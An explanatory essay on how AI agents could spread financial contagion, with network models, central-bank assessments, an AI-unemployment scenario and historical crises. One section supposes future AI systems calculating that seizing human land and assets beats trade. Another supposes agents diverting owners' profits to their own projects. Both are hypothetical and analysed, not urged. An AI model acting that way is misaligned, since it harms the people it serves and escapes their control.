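Suppose a company's agents buy computing time in advance and resell it by the hour to other companies' agents. The price of computing time halves overnight, and the company can't pay what it owes. Its failure can cause losses at a bakery with twelve employees by four routes, even though the baker has never heard of the company.

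### Four routes to a bakery

Unpaid debts are the most familiar way for losses to spread. The company borrowed £50 million from a credit fund and can repay only £20 million. The fund can cover £20 million of the £30 million loss with its own money, so it repays its bank £10 million too little. The bank survives, but it keeps £1 of capital, its owners' money, for every £10 it lends. Losing £10 million of capital means it must lend £100 million less unless it can raise more. It therefore refuses some loans, including one for the baker's new oven.

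The fund also sold corporate bonds in a hurry when it expected the loss. A fire sale like this, a forced sale at a low price, reduces the value of what others hold. If the bonds fall by 3%, a bakery employee who retires that week with £100,000 of pension savings, 40% of it in the same bonds, loses £1,200. She has no contract with the fund, so a list of who owes money to whom would not show that she was at risk. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) simulates how losses spread this way between funds that own some of the same assets.

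Forced selling can happen without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 cites market intelligence that hedge funds cutting their debts contributed to a rise in French government bond yields, meaning the bonds' prices fell. The effect on other markets, including British government bonds, was limited.

Payments can stop even when nobody has lost any money. Suppose the failed company and the baker use the same payment firm. On Friday morning, the firm receives thousands of contradictory orders from agents and halts all transfers while its staff work out which are valid. The baker can't pay wages, although she has the money. If the transfers go through on Monday, she loses nothing, but an employee whose rent is due on Saturday may have to borrow. To settle such a dispute quickly, the payment firm must know which system started each transaction, whom it represented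 and what authority it had. Financial institutions still have to work out how to establish this, according to Business Quarter.

The fault can also start outside finance. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* that the failure of an AI system governing an energy grid or telecom network could paralyse digital payments and trading platforms.

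An outage at a common supplier can spread losses even between businesses that have no debts to each other and no assets in common. Suppose the failed company's agents ran on a language model, and the model's maker switches it off because it suspects the model caused the losses. The same model also orders the baker's flour, plans her delivery firm's routes and answers the phone at her bank. All three services stop on the same morning, and she has to throw away a day's bread.

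More capital would help the bank survive unpaid debts and fire sales, but it would not get the wages paid during an outage. For that, the bank needs a second payment system or staff who can process payments by hand.

### How links between firms absorb and spread losses

Most theory of financial contagion concerns unpaid debts. In 2000, Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale described four banks that hold deposits with one another, so that each can draw on the others when its own customers need cash. The effects of a failure depend on the pattern of these deposits. Suppose one bank fails to repay £90 million, and each of the others can absorb a loss of £40 million. If the bank owes the money equally to all three, each loses £30 million and survives. If it owes everything to one neighbour, that neighbour fails too, has to sell long-term assets at a loss, and passes losses on to its own creditors.

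Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, extended the analysis to large networks with random links. Each bank spreads its claims evenly over its counterparties, the firms on the other side of its contracts, and recovers nothing from one that defaults. If the bank has a capital buffer K, claims on others worth A and j counterparties, a single default ruins it when

K / A < 1 / j

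The same rule works for any firm that others owe money to. Suppose a firm's claims on others are worth 20% of its assets and its buffer is 4%. If the claims are split equally among 4 counterparties, one default costs the firm 5% of its assets and ruins it. If they are split equally among 10, each default costs 2%, so the firm survives one default, two use up the buffer exactly, and three ruin it.

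A fire sale elsewhere can weaken the firm beforehand. If the other 80% of its assets fall in price by 3%, it loses 2.4% of its total assets and its buffer shrinks to 1.6%. A single default among ten counterparties is then enough to ruin it.

Without a fire sale, this firm fails when more than a fifth of its counterparties default, however many it has. The table shows how likely this is when a given share of all firms has already failed, assuming the firm's counterparties are a random sample of all firms.

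| Share of all firms that have failed | Chance of ruin with 4 counterparties | With 10 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 34% | 7% | 1% |
| 20% | 59% | 32% | 42% |
| 30% | 76% | 62% | 92% |

With 50 counterparties, the firm is almost perfectly safe while failures are rare, but almost certain to fail once they are common. Every other firm with 50 counterparties becomes just as vulnerable at about the same time. Gai and Kapadia call such systems robust yet fragile, because more links make contagion less likely but more widespread when it happens. The Bank of England's later edition, *Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010), adds that the financial system withstood fairly large shocks before 2007, but that this was not a reliable guide to its future strength.

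Contagion also has a kind of loop gain, which is the average number of further firms that one failure ruins. If each failed firm owes money to 5 others and a quarter of those creditors can't survive a single default, the gain is 1.25 and failures multiply. If each owes money to 15 others but only 4% of those creditors can't survive a single default, the gain is 0.6, and one failure leads to an average of 2.5 failures in total, counting the first.

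*Sharp Transitions and Systemic Risk in Sparse Financial Networks* (Bendel, 2026) proves that when the gain is below 1, the number of failures after a small shock grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of the number of firms. If an economy grows from 10,000 firms to 100 million, this limit only quadruples. Adding millions of AI agents would therefore not be dangerous in itself, but it would be if they pushed the gain above 1, where a small shock can spread through much of the system.

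### When the shock exceeds everyone's spare money

In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) worked out how large a shock must be before dense links between banks become harmful. In their model, banks must pay depositors, wages and taxes before they repay one another. A bank's spare money is what it normally has left after those first payments. Evenly spread links are the safest arrangement if the initial loss is smaller than all the banks' combined spare money, but among the worst if it is larger.

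Suppose ten banks have £1 million of spare money each, so the threshold is £10 million. They owe one another large sums and can raise nothing by selling their long-term investments. One bank then suffers a loss:

| Who owes money to whom | Loss of £7.5 million | Loss of £12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank owes everything to the next, in a ring | 7 banks fail | All 10 fail; depositors, staff and the tax office lose £2 million |
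| Each bank owes the same amount to all others | 1 bank fails | All 10 fail; depositors, staff and the tax office lose £2 million |
| Two separate groups of five, with equal debts inside each | 5 banks fail; depositors, staff and the tax office lose £2.5 million | 5 banks fail; depositors, staff and the tax office lose £7 million |

Separating the groups saves five banks from the larger loss, but it more than triples what depositors, staff and the tax office lose, because nobody outside the group helps to absorb the shock. Acemoglu and his colleagues still rank separate groups higher, because every failed bank abandons long-term investments that would have paid off. Depositors at the five failed banks would probably have preferred the denser network.

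Whether to link an economy of AI agents to the human one depends partly on the size of the losses agents can cause. If agents mostly cause small losses, each economy's buffers can absorb the other's losses, so links make both safer. If agents can cause losses larger than all those buffers, links spread the damage. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) similarly reports that having no links is best when large shocks are likely, while linking all firms is best when most shocks are small. Nobody has a good estimate of how large the losses from agent markets could be.

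### What agents could change in such a network

Gai and Kapadia assume that links between banks stay fixed in a crisis, because losses spread too quickly for the banks to react. AI agents might be quick enough. An agent that checks its owner's borrowers every second could stop lending to one at the first bad news and spare its owner the loss.

But the borrower would lose its credit in the same second. Suppose a sound firm borrows 20% of its funds from ten lenders in equal one-day loans and keeps 4% in cash. It can repay two lenders who leave, but when a third leaves, it has to start selling assets. Here the trouble spreads from lenders to borrowers, and it can ruin a firm that would have repaid everyone.

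Faster payment can also remove links between firms. Firms often pay their suppliers weeks after delivery, and until then the supplier has a claim that may go unpaid. If agents paid on delivery, most of these claims would never exist. If a firm with a 4% buffer reduced its claims on others from 20% of its assets to 3%, it could survive even if every counterparty defaulted. Acemoglu and his colleagues likewise found that scaling up all debts between banks makes any network more fragile, so agents' effect on total debt may matter as much as how quickly they trade.

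Agents may create exposures that no person has mapped. If an agent splits a task among five others, and each agent that receives a part splits it the same way for two more rounds, the first agent's owner depends on 155 other agents but may know only five of them. Gai and Kapadia noted that regulators already had little information about the links between banks in 2008. In their model, shocks that look identical beforehand can have very different consequences depending on where they hit.

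A supervisor of agent markets could have a complete map of who trades with whom and still misjudge which firm is most dangerous. Acemoglu and his colleagues found that some popular measures of how central a bank is may fail to identify the most dangerous one when shocks are large. The supervisor would also need to know how much each firm can lose before it stops paying others.

Having many counterparties may not protect a firm if they all depend on the same supplier. Suppose a firm has ten counterparties, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that three or more fail is about 1 in 9,000. Now suppose that half of each counterparty's risk comes from a single AI supplier, whose failure would bring down all ten. The chance that three or more fail rises to about 1 in 200. Each counterparty's own chance of failing is still about 1%, so a firm that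 checked them one at a time would not detect the added risk.

This danger is separate from that of agents making the same trades. In the tests by Ross and colleagues, language models from the same company didn't trade significantly more alike than models from different companies. But even models that trade differently can go offline at the same time if they run in the same data centre.

A large supplier may nevertheless be the more reliable one. If it fails for one day a year, while each of five smaller suppliers fails for two days, all on different dates, then each bakery loses less business with the large supplier and has good reason to choose it. But if every bakery does so, the town has no bread on the day that supplier fails. When the bakeries are spread across all five smaller suppliers, customers can always go to one that is still open.

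### What the official assessments found

Dependence on common suppliers is the best measured of these links. Around one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside provider, according to European Central Bank (ECB) research reported in EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Most major incidents had limited effects, and malicious acts caused a fairly small share of them. None has become systemic in the euro area banking system.

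A few large providers outside the EU handle much of the banks' outsourced computing, so a serious failure at one of them could hit many banks at once. The ECB also sees a benefit in this concentration, because large providers may have early access to the most advanced AI models and the expertise to use them to defend their clients. It suggests that households hold enough cash in case digital payments fail.

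These figures cover technology suppliers of all kinds, including AI companies. Figures on AI itself are less informative about contagion. Roughly a fifth of EU companies used some form of AI in 2025, up from between 13% and 14% the year before, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Supervisors cannot tell from these adoption rates how much one firm's agents owe another's.

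The ECB research concludes that a shared provider can expose financial firms to the same failure even if they use AI for different tasks. For example, a failure in one model could affect both a bank that uses it to score loans and an asset manager that uses it to pick shares. The research also identifies a slower link, through borrowers whose businesses AI is changing. A bank that uses no AI could still lose money on a loan to a translation agency whose customers have switched to AI.

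The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, says that heavy reliance on a few outside providers increases operational risk for companies and public authorities. A week later, the Bank of England similarly judged that advances in AI, notably in agents and in models that anyone can download, were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. The Bank said these advances were also deepening the links between financial firms through common technologies and providers. It added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents.

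The Bank also found that the British financial system had been resilient to the shocks of 2026 and that stress in one market had spread little to others. But robust-yet-fragile networks also limit the spread of stress until a shock is large enough.

The broadest assessment is the one Cecchetti and colleagues wrote in December 2025 for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. They list, in order of importance, eleven features of today's AI that can worsen systemic risk. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems comes first, followed by the small number of providers and the use of similar models, while speed is only fifth.

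This order is a judgement, though the network models give it some support. A fast market with few debts and large buffers can be safe, but supervisors can't tell whether the buffers are large enough unless they can see the links. Their powers are also limited because they have no authority over the main companies that develop AI.

Contagion through the agents' own dealings remains conjecture. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) write in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that research into such risks is only beginning. They identified risks by constructing scenarios, including one in which AI agents trade electricity on a smart grid and may herd, collude or cause chaotic price movements. Central banks can use scenarios to find routes of contagion that nobody had considered, but not to estimate how likely those routes are or how much money would be lost.

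### Risks from the financing of AI companies

The Bank of England's warnings about AI and "interconnections" cover both the links between firms that use AI and the way AI companies raise money, which it calls "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The ECB notes that such deals make it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

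The Bank of England expects the biggest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The ECB thinks a fall in the value of AI-related assets would not badly hurt banks directly, but its effects could reach them through investment funds and other non-banks.

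In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at the ECB's annual forum, Adrian (2026) treats the valuations of AI companies and AI's effect on how finance works as separate questions. A pension fund could lose a great deal on AI shares even if no agent had ever bought anything, and agents could spread losses even while every AI company was financially healthy. The two risks would occur together if an AI company ran out of money and had to shut down a model that thousands of other firms depend on, because its investors would lose money and its customers would lose service.

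## When the AI-run part outgrows the human part

The damage from a failure among AI companies or their agents depends on how much of the economy they run. Suppose agents run a sector that produces 5% of all output, and that it grows by 30% a year while the rest grows by 2%. At these rates, which are illustrative and not forecasts, the sector produces more than half of all output after about twelve years.

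| Year | AI-run share of output | A 10% loss in that sector, as a share of total output | The same loss, as a share of the human-run part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 15% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 37% | 3.7% | 6% |
| 12 | 49% | 4.9% | 10% |
| 15 | 67% | 6.7% | 20% |
| 20 | 87% | 8.7% | 67% |

The last column matters if people have to cover the loss. A government that taxes only human-run businesses could afford a rescue in year 5 but not in year 20.

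These growth rates would be hard to achieve, because the whole economy would be growing by about 16% a year once the two parts were equal. Falling prices could also keep the sector small in money terms. If its prices fall by 20% a year while its output grows by 30%, its sales grow by only 4% (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04), and it would take about 150 years to exceed half of the economy.

### From lost wages to lost sales

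Most households live on wages, so an AI-run sector that grows by replacing workers could reduce the spending that other businesses depend on. The clearest statement of this worry is Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028. The investment research firm published it in February 2026 and called it a scenario, not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo had helped cause that week's fall in share prices.

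In the memo, American unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index falls 38% from its peak. The loop that leads there has four steps, each with its own assumptions:

1. Agents replace paid work. An agent that costs $200 a month can do the job of a product manager who earns $180,000 a year. AI can also do most of the new jobs that displaced workers might have moved into.
2. Wages fall. The product manager becomes an Uber driver and earns $45,000, and thousands of others like her push down the pay of existing drivers. Labour's share of national output drops from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028.
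3. Spending falls. White-collar workers hold half of all jobs but account for about 75% of discretionary spending, so losing 2% of their jobs cuts that spending by 3–4%. Savings hide the problem for two or three quarters.
4. Firms cut costs with more agents. A company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall, so weak sales don't stop it from buying more AI.

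Defaults on business loans and doubts about mortgages then speed up the decline through the financial links that spread losses in any crisis. In the memo, the American economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, so nobody can check its main claims yet.

In step 4, the company's staff lose $30 million in pay, its AI suppliers receive $15 million more, and the company keeps the other $15 million. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff would have spent 90% of the lost pay, and that for every $1 drop in spending, firms replace another $0.80 of wages in the same way.

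| What happens to the $30 million | First fall in spending | Fall after all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients spend none of it | $27 million | $96 million |
| Recipients spend 40% | $15 million | $25 million |
| Recipients spend 40%, but taxes return half of the lost pay to workers | $7.5 million | $9 million |
| Recipients spend 90% | 0 | 0 |

The loop gain is below 1 in every row. If recipients spend 40%, firms would have to cut more than $2 of wages for each $1 of lost sales before each round of losses became larger than the last. The feedback loop with "no natural brake" that Citrini Research describes depends less on how firms react to weak sales than on AI getting better and cheaper every quarter. Each improvement is a new shock, even if the effects of the last one are fading.

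### What the economists reply

Citadel Securities, a large market maker, published a rebuttal by Frank Flight within days. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral doomsday AI essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises its main points. Flight argues that the money workers lose becomes income for owners and suppliers, who will reinvest it, distribute it, pay tax on it or spend it, so lower wages need not reduce total spending. According to Flight, the scenario requires both that labour income collapses and that owners spend nothing.

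That overstates what a downturn requires, since spending falls whenever recipients spend a smaller share of the money than the workers did. The reply also concerns only total spending. If money moves from restaurants to data centres, total demand can stay steady while the restaurants close.

Another reply is that AI lowers costs and therefore prices, so the same wage buys more. This weakens the third step for people who keep their jobs, but the argument fails if firms keep the savings as profit. Lower prices would also do little for the product manager. They would have to fall by 75% before $45,000 bought what $180,000 used to, and her mortgage payment wouldn't fall at all.

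Flight also doubts that agents will replace workers so quickly. Companies adopt new technology slowly at first, and replacing white-collar work would take far more computing power than they use now. If the extra demand makes computing more expensive than labour, firms will keep their staff. But on the memo's numbers, the agent costs one seventy-fifth of the manager's salary, so its price could rise a long way before she was cheaper. Flight cited an 11% rise in job postings for software engineers, but that was in early 2026, and agents have improved a lot since.

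Slow organisations may limit the pace of change more than computing costs do. In the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, the economist Anil Kashyap calls the memo's pace implausible for large organisations. The Center had asked finance experts whether an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many white-collar workers. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. Because the question was about share prices, the answers are only indirect evidence about wages and spending.

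Flight predicts that people will find new things to want, as they did after 1930, when John Maynard Keynes wrongly forecast a 15-hour working week. New wants create new jobs and so limit the fall in wages, but only if people do those jobs better or more cheaply than agents.

To support spending directly, central banks can lower interest rates so that people borrow and buy more, and governments can tax AI profits to pay for benefits. But lower rates also make it cheaper to build data centres, and they don't change the price of an agent. Governments may also use good remedies too late. In the memo, federal tax receipts run 12% below forecast just when more households need help, because much of the government's revenue comes from wages, and Congress considers a tax on AI computing but can't agree on one.

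Even if all these replies are right about the economy as a whole, workers may wait a long time to benefit. British output per person grew in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this the "Engels pause". According to Lichtenberg, Allen thinks a similar pause began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s.

### Why firms don't stop

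Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) show in *The AI Layoff Trap* why competition keeps firms from holding back from replacing workers, even when they can see the danger. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the resulting loss of sales is spread across all the firms in its industry.

Suppose a job costs $100 in wages and AI can do it for $30. Displaced workers replace 30% of their lost pay and spend half of their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales per job:

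0.5 × (1 − 0.3) × $100 = $35

With ten equal firms, a firm that replaces a worker saves $70 and loses only $3.50 of its own sales. Suppose the cost of adapting the work rises steadily from $0 for the easiest job to $100 for the hardest. Each firm then replaces 66.5% of its jobs, although they would all earn the most if every firm stopped at 35%. Automation raises profits by about $1.20 per original job, compared with $6.10 if every firm had stopped there.

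A firm does best by automating this much whatever its rivals do, so a promise to automate less would not last. A universal basic income would support spending without changing how much any firm chooses to automate. A tax on each replaced job would change that choice, and in this example the right tax is $31.50, the part of the lost sales that falls on the other nine firms.

The model supports a narrower claim than Citrini Research makes. Firms in the model decide only once, so it shows too much automation but no spiral. The basic version also assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, and the problem is smaller if they spend something. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little instead.

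### Institutions that no longer need people

Even if demand holds up because owners spend freely and the government pays generous benefits, people could live well and still lose influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and states serve people partly because they depend on human work and participation. That dependence weakens as AI replaces people in one role after another. People could lose influence this way even if no AI system seizes power and each does exactly what its designers intended.

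The growth example shows how the government could come to depend less on the human part of the economy. If both parts pay the same tax rate, human-run businesses supply 95% of the government's revenue at first and only a third after fifteen years. A general strike by human workers would nearly bankrupt the government in the first year but would do much less damage to its finances in the fifteenth.

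But institutions also serve people for reasons other than economic need. Pensioners don't work, yet governments protect their incomes, because pensioners vote and most workers expect to grow old. The evidence from oil states is mixed. Several Gulf monarchies pay their citizens generous benefits but give them little political say, while Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that are strong before the money arrives may survive it. But even Norway still depends on its people to staff its government, courts and army, and AI could eventually take over much of that work.

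Kulveit and colleagues go further, arguing that permanent disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction because human flourishing takes a lot of resources. That is a much bigger step, since people would have to lose their votes and their property without managing to reverse course. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A deep recession or a political backlash could interrupt that progress. The income loop might therefore slow the longer-run decline, though in the Citrini scenario AI budgets keep growing through the recession.

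### Trade under contract and property law

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that bringing AI systems under contract and property law would give AIs and people reasons to keep trading. A system that can't own anything or enforce a promise gains little from cooperating, but one that earns money from every deal would lose that income in a conflict. Their argument concerns future systems with goals of their own, whereas today's agents act for their owners and own nothing.

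In an invented example, an AI system gains 10 a year from trade with people, and a gain that comes a year later is worth 90% as much to it. Peaceful trade is then worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. If the system could seize assets that yield 6 a year, they would be worth 60, but the conflict would cost 30, leaving 30. Trade is therefore the better choice for the system.

The size of the AI-run sector can reverse this. Suppose AI systems come to trade mostly with one another, so that trade with people yields only 4 a year, and grow strong enough to reduce the cost of conflict to 10. Trade is now worth 40 and seizure 50. This can happen while people are still useful, as long as trade with them is worth less than the land and energy they hold, minus the cost of taking them.

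The law can still help people, because AI systems would rely on it to deal with one another. A court that let one owner's property be taken could do the same to the next, so AI owners would have a reason to defend human property too. But this reason is weak if courts can easily make an exception for humans. Contract law protects only people who have something to trade, so owning property matters more as wages fall.

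### Whether human owners keep their share

If people own the AI-run sector, they can live on its profits instead of wages. Owners have often kept their income long after their work was needed, as landlords have for centuries. But a legal claim can lose its value without anyone breaking the law. A woman whose pension fund holds shares in hotels and banks owns little of the new sector if the sector's growth happens in companies the fund never bought. Even a fund that bought the right companies may not know whether the agents running them keep too much for their own projects, unless someone supervises those agents. If this reduces the owners' stake by 5% each year, they have 54% of it left after twelve years.

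Giving AI systems property rights would add competitors for the same wealth. An AI system that owns what it earns can reinvest nearly all of it, while people have to spend some of their income on food and housing. Contract and property law could therefore make conflict less likely and still leave people with a shrinking share of wealth.

Broad ownership would help with both spending and political influence. The Citrini memo includes a proposal for a public fund that would collect part of the returns on AI and pay them to households. Firms are unlikely to share their profits voluntarily. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, no firm would choose to share profits with its workers, since it would bear the full cost and get only a fraction of the extra sales.

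In Citrini Research's scenario, households that lose their salaries draw on their retirement accounts to pay their mortgages. A family that sells its shares in 2027 for this reason gets none of the profits when the AI-run sector passes half of the economy ten years later.

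## Historical cases of economic integration and crisis

No country has had an AI-run sector that outgrew the rest of its economy, but people have often linked economies that differed in size, speed or rules. Some of these links spread crises from one economy to another, and at least one made the connected economies more stable. The outcome depended largely on what kind of financial claims crossed the border and who could intervene when those claims lost value.

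### The gold standard in the 1930s

Under the gold standard, a central bank promised to exchange its money for a fixed weight of gold. This fixed the exchange rates between the countries that made the promise and tied their credit policies together. If investors swapped German marks for gold, Germany's central bank had to raise interest rates to keep the gold it had left, even in a recession. A country that gained gold could hoard it, so most of the pressure fell on the countries that were losing it.

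The shock was the American downturn of 1929, followed by financial crises in Austria, Germany and Britain in the summer of 1931. Britain left the gold standard that September, while France stayed on it until 1936. Eichengreen and Sachs (1984) compared ten European countries in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s* and fitted lines to the results. The table uses those lines to estimate the change from 1929 to 1935 for a country whose currency kept its gold value and for one whose currency lost 41% of it, as Britain's did.

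| | Currency kept its gold value | Currency lost 41% |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −15% | +13% |
| Export volume | −36% | −5% |
| Wages relative to wholesale prices | +38% | +11% |
| Central bank's interest rate | −0.8 points | −2.4 points |
| Gold reserves | −40% | +34% |

A cheaper currency helped exporters and raised prices relative to wages, so firms could profitably produce more. It also let the central bank cut interest rates without worrying about losing its gold reserves.

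Ten countries are a small sample, and the line for industrial production explains only a little over half of the differences between them. Strong growth might also have made it easier to leave gold. Eichengreen and Sachs reply that devaluation came before recovery in every case, and that memories of the 1920s largely determined when each country left. The French would not consider devaluing again after repeated currency crises between 1922 and 1926, while the British had no such memories and hardly discussed returning to gold.

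The last row of the table shows that countries that left the gold standard gained gold. Much of it came from the countries that stayed, which then had to keep credit even tighter. Each departure also made investors wonder which country would leave next, so the crises moved from one country to another. Investors and central banks sold foreign currencies and bought gold as a precaution, which reduced the amount of money that the world's gold could support.

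Eichengreen and Sachs conclude that a joint devaluation would have worked better. If all the countries had lowered their currencies' gold value together and expanded their money supplies to match, interest rates would have fallen everywhere and no country would have lost gold to another. According to *Relaxing the External Constraint*, leaving the gold standard was a necessary first step to recovery without such coordination, but it also made exchange rates more volatile and harder to predict.

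### East Asia in 1997 and 1998

Short-term borrowing in dollars linked economic integration to the Asian crisis. In the early 1990s, Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea made it much easier for their banks and companies to borrow abroad. Thailand opened the Bangkok International Banking Facility, through which foreign bank loans grew from $8 billion in 1993 to $50 billion in 1996. Indonesia went from 74 private banks to 206 in six years. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects and the Developing Countries* (1998) concludes that these countries joined global financial markets faster than they built the institutions to supervise their own banks.

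Foreign loans were cheaper than local ones, and governments held exchange rates nearly fixed, so borrowers mostly ignored the risk that their own currency might fall. By June 1997, short-term foreign debt in five East Asian countries averaged 134% of their central banks' foreign currency reserves. If all the lenders had asked for their money back within a year, there would not have been enough dollars to pay them.

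Thailand's property and share prices fell, which weakened banks that had lent against these assets, and its export growth slowed sharply in 1996. The central bank supported failing lenders while also trying to defend the baht, but stopped defending the currency in July 1997. Radelet and Sachs (1998), in *The East Asian Financial Crisis*, report the private capital flows that followed in Thailand, Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia and the Philippines. Their 1997 figures are estimates from January 1998.

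| Net private flow into the five countries | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from commercial banks | $55.5 billion | −$21.3 billion |
| Loans from other private lenders | $18.4 billion | $13.7 billion |
| Portfolio investment in shares | $12.1 billion | −$11.6 billion |
| Direct investment, such as factories | $7.0 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Total | $93.0 billion | −$12.1 billion |

The swing of $105 billion was about 11% of the five countries' annual output before the crisis. Bank loans accounted for almost three quarters of it, while direct investment did not fall at all. A bank can refuse to renew a three-month loan, but an investor who has built a factory can't move it out of the country in a week.

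Trade explains little of how the crisis spread from Thailand to its neighbours. Thailand bought only about 2% of South Korea's exports and 2% of Indonesia's. Lenders saw that the neighbours had the same kind of short-term debt and stopped renewing loans there too, although that debt had been high for years without causing much concern. The South Korean won lost half its value in two months. Indonesia's rupiah fell by 25–30% by the end of November and then by a further two thirds in two months, so a company that owed dollars needed more than four times as many rupiah to repay them.

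Radelet and Sachs use a simple model to show how such a panic can ruin a healthy borrower. Suppose a company owes 100, of which 40 is due now and the rest next year with 10% interest. Its factory will be worth 130 next year but would fetch only 60 if scrapped today. The company could borrow 40, repay the lenders whose loans are due, and owe 110 next year, which the factory would cover. But no single lender may lend it more than 4, so it needs ten of them. A lender who expects the other nine to refuse will also refuse, because the company will then default at once. If all ten refuse, the factory is scrapped and the creditors get 60 instead of their full 100 with interest.

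This resembles a bank run, except that new lenders stay away instead of existing depositors withdrawing their money. It also shows the difference between a borrower who can't pay today and one who can never pay. In early 1995, Mexico was the first kind of borrower. Its government had to repay about $28 billion of short-term dollar debt within months and had about $6 billion of reserves, but the whole debt was only around 10% of annual output. After the United States and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) organised an emergency loan, Mexico's economy recovered strongly in 1996, and the government repaid the loan early.

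The IMF blamed the Asian crisis mainly on corruption, insider dealing and weak banks in the affected countries. Radelet and Sachs partly agree but argue that these problems can't explain why the same countries had grown fast for a generation, or why foreigners lent heavily to them until the last moment. The evidence supports a combination of the two views. Malaysia and the Philippines had short-term debts below 100% of reserves and, according to the World Bank, avoided the need for emergency loans, which suggests that the debts mattered a great deal. Yet their currencies still lost about a third of their value after adjusting for inflation, so low short-term debt only partly protected them.

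The World Bank expected bank rescues to cost several countries 20–30% of their annual output or more. It conservatively estimated that 25 million people in Indonesia and Thailand would fall into poverty in 1998.

### From American mortgages to European banks

The countries in the Asian crisis were poorer than their lenders and had weaker supervision. Neither was true of Europe in 2007, when losses on American mortgages reached banks in Germany, France and Belgium.

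European banks had bought large amounts of securities backed by American home loans. The securities paid dollars over many years, but the banks had few American depositors, so they financed the purchases with short-term dollar loans. McGuire and von Peter, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, later estimated that the major European banks had to keep renewing at least $1 trillion of this funding in mid-2007, and perhaps twice that. American money market funds, which promise investors daily access to their cash, were an important source of these loans.

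The shock came when American house prices fell and more borrowers stopped paying. It reached Europe in stages:

1. In July 2007, the German bank IKB needed a rescue because a company it had set up to invest in American mortgages could no longer renew its short-term debts.
2. In August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds worth about €1.6 billion, saying that it could no longer value some of their American assets. Banks across Europe became reluctant to lend to one another because they couldn't tell who held similar assets.
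3. In September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. A money market fund that had lent to Lehman could no longer repay its investors in full, and investors pulled more than $300 billion out of similar funds within weeks. Those funds then stopped renewing their loans to European banks.
4. By the end of that month, governments were rescuing Fortis, Dexia and Hypo Real Estate. Hypo's main problem was a subsidiary in Dublin that made long-term loans to governments and paid for them with short-term borrowing.

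The trouble spread to Hypo's subsidiary, which did not own bad American mortgages but depended on the same short-term lenders as banks that did. A supervisor who checked the subsidiary for those mortgages would have missed the danger.

Europe's central banks could create as many euros or pounds as they liked, but European banks owed dollars. The dollar shortage eased only after the US Federal Reserve lent dollars through foreign central banks. South Korea had the same problem with its dollar debts in 1997, so rich countries with experienced supervisors had repeated the Asian borrowers' main mistake on a much larger scale.

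### The euro area from 2010 to 2012

Countries that share a currency don't need foreign currency to repay each other, which should have made the euro area safer than East Asia. Investors believed it was safer. In the mid-2000s, the Greek government paid less than half a percentage point more interest than the German government on ten-year bonds, and German and French banks lent freely to Greece, Ireland and Spain.

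Each government in the euro area remained responsible for rescuing its own banks, and no government could create euros. Ireland's banks had borrowed abroad to finance a property boom. When the boom ended, the Irish government guaranteed the banks' debts and eventually put about €64 billion into them, close to 40% of a year's output. In November 2010, Ireland needed an emergency loan from other European countries and the IMF. Government debt rose from around a quarter of annual output in 2007 to about 120% in 2012.

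In the United States, Washington Mutual, a large savings bank based in Seattle, failed in September 2008. The federal deposit insurer took it over and sold it, and the state of Washington paid nothing. If the state had been responsible for the bank, as Ireland was for its banks, the failure could have bankrupted the state.

Banks and governments in the euro area could also weaken each other, because banks owned a lot of their own government's debt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the market value of a government's bonds falls by €10 billion. Its banks hold 40% of the bonds, so they lose €4 billion, and the government borrows €4 billion to cover the loss. If each extra €1 of debt lowers the value of all its bonds by €1.50, the bonds lose a further €6 billion. Each fall thus causes another 0.6 times as large (a loop gain of 0.6), and the total fall is €25 billion. If a common European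 fund covered three quarters of the banks' losses, the gain would be 0.15 and the total fall less than €12 billion. Sharing the cost of bank rescues can therefore reduce the total cost.

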